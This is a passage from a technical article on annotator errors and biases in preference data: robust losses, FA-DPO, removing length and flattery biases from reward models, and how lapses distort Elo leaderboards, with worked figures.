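If annotators lapse on 20% of comparisons, a win rate of 73.1% falls to 68.5%. The equivalent flip rate is 10%, so the formula gives $(0.685 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.731$, the correct rate.

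Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The formula turns 60% into 62.5%, which raises the longer answer's advantage from 0.41 to 0.51 in log-odds. A loss that assumes random flips enlarges the bias it was supposed to remove, because it treats the 60% as a stronger preference that random flips have weakened.

Other methods make similar assumptions. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds on losses that tolerate symmetric noise, and one of its tests randomly flips 10–40% of the labels in a dataset made from images of handwritten digits. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* criticizes most robust methods for assuming uniform error rates, because people disagree more about ambiguous prompts. It calls learning from labels with varying error rates an open challenge.

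#### Flip rates that depend on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents FA-DPO, a method that lets the probability of a flipped label vary between pairs. It assumes that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the label may then flip. The method estimates the probability of a flip from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the answers' implied rewards. It gives less weight to labels that have probably flipped, and can reverse a label if the estimated probability exceeds 50%.

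Xu and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated flips to UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, Pythia-1B, a small model, reached 70.8% accuracy on clean pairs when trained with their method, compared with 54.1% with the best competing method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 78.9% and 66.6%. But the simulated flips depended on the same kinds of features that the method uses and followed the same type of formula. The researchers made the test harder by letting the method use only the length features, but real annotators' mistakes may still follow a different pattern.

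Directional error also remains out of reach. The method's features are the same whichever answer the annotator chose, so it cannot represent someone who makes mistakes only in favor of long answers. If the true preference is even, any flip rate $\epsilon$ gives

$$(1-\epsilon) \times 0.5 + \epsilon \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

Flips can never turn an even choice into 60%, so the method would interpret the 60% as a real preference for the longer answer.

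Developers can remove directional error in training only if they know the conditions in which annotators gave their labels. They could include the extra terms of the calibration equation during training and drop them when scoring new answers. If annotators who see pairs in random order choose the longer answer 50% of the time early in a session and 60% late in it, a term for time in the session can account for the difference.

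### Removing a bias after training

A developer who finds that a reward model favors some feature can try to remove the preference directly, whatever caused it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The paper examines part of the training data for several public reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was the recorded choice 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%.

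They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared the reward models' choices with people's. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

A small bias in the labels can become a large one partly because a reward model gives each answer a fixed score. A model that learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would add about 0.18 to the score of the answer with jargon. If two answers were otherwise equal, it would rank the one with jargon higher every time, not 54.4% of the time. Counting which answer scores higher therefore makes a weak bias look strong, but best-of-N selection can have the same effect in practice because it also picks the highest-scoring answer.

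Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with added pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always the rejected one. Their disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Retraining reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the researchers had to know which features to target.

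Corrections can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems with short and long versions of correct answers. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to avoid this, penalized them. The researchers removed a direction corresponding to length from each model's internal activations, which narrowed the gap in scores between long and short answers in both kinds of model. The same technique reduced biases related to expressions of uncertainty and to the order of options within a text, but it didn't work well for sycophancy or for preferences for a particular language model's style.

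Emotional validation may be more like sycophancy than length, because whether it is appropriate depends on the prompt. If so, removing a single direction would probably not correct a preference for validation.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a public reward model and a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and concluded that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or lowering quality.

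They recommend testing the answers a model writes after optimization, because a correction can look successful on the original test pairs and still fail on those answers. For a bias caused by annotators' state, that would mean checking the answers for length, confidence and agreement as well as warmth.

### Errors in model rankings

Rankings assign each model one latent score, so random errors that affect all models equally shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. The order can change when labeling conditions differ between models.

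Suppose two equally good models would each beat the same baseline in 70% of comparisons. Rested annotators judge the first. Tired annotators with a lapse rate of 20% judge the second, which therefore wins

$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.66$$

or 66% of the time. In log-odds, the models score 0.85 and 0.66. On the Elo scale that many leaderboards use, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, the second model is 32 points behind. The ranking implies that the first model would beat it in 54.6% of direct comparisons, when the true figure is 50%.

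Collecting more votes makes this error more convincing. With about 2,100 votes for each model, the difference has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on a standard test.

The same lapse rate produces errors of different sizes depending on a model's true win rate, as the table shows.

| True win rate | Recorded win rate | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 14 |
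| 70% | 66% | 32 |
| 80% | 74% | 59 |
| 90% | 82% | 118 |
| 95% | 86% | 196 |

A very weak baseline therefore makes a ranking more sensitive to inattentive annotators. Lapses raise the win rates of models that are worse than the baseline, so one that should win 30% of the time wins 34%.

Errors can also spread through the ranking. Suppose rested annotators compared a third model only with the second, and the two tied. The Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores, so the third model's score is also 32 points too low, even though no tired annotator saw its answers. Comparing each model with several others, under mixed conditions, reduces this problem.

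Content-related errors can be larger. If annotators' preference for length adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a model with longer answers wins, that model gains about 70 rating points over an equally good rival. Public leaderboards may have a further problem, because visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, about training data, that people are more likely to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts, since they may believe the mistake a prompt contains. They have not tested this, but the same tendency would favor models that agree with users in a ranking.

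A developer can correct for lapses by estimating their rate from anchor pairs with an obvious winner. For the second model, the correction gives $(0.66 - 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70$, the true win rate. But it widens the margin of error by 25%, so the developer needs about 56% more votes for the same precision. If the tired annotators also preferred longer answers, the correction would enlarge that bias, just as the robust loss would.
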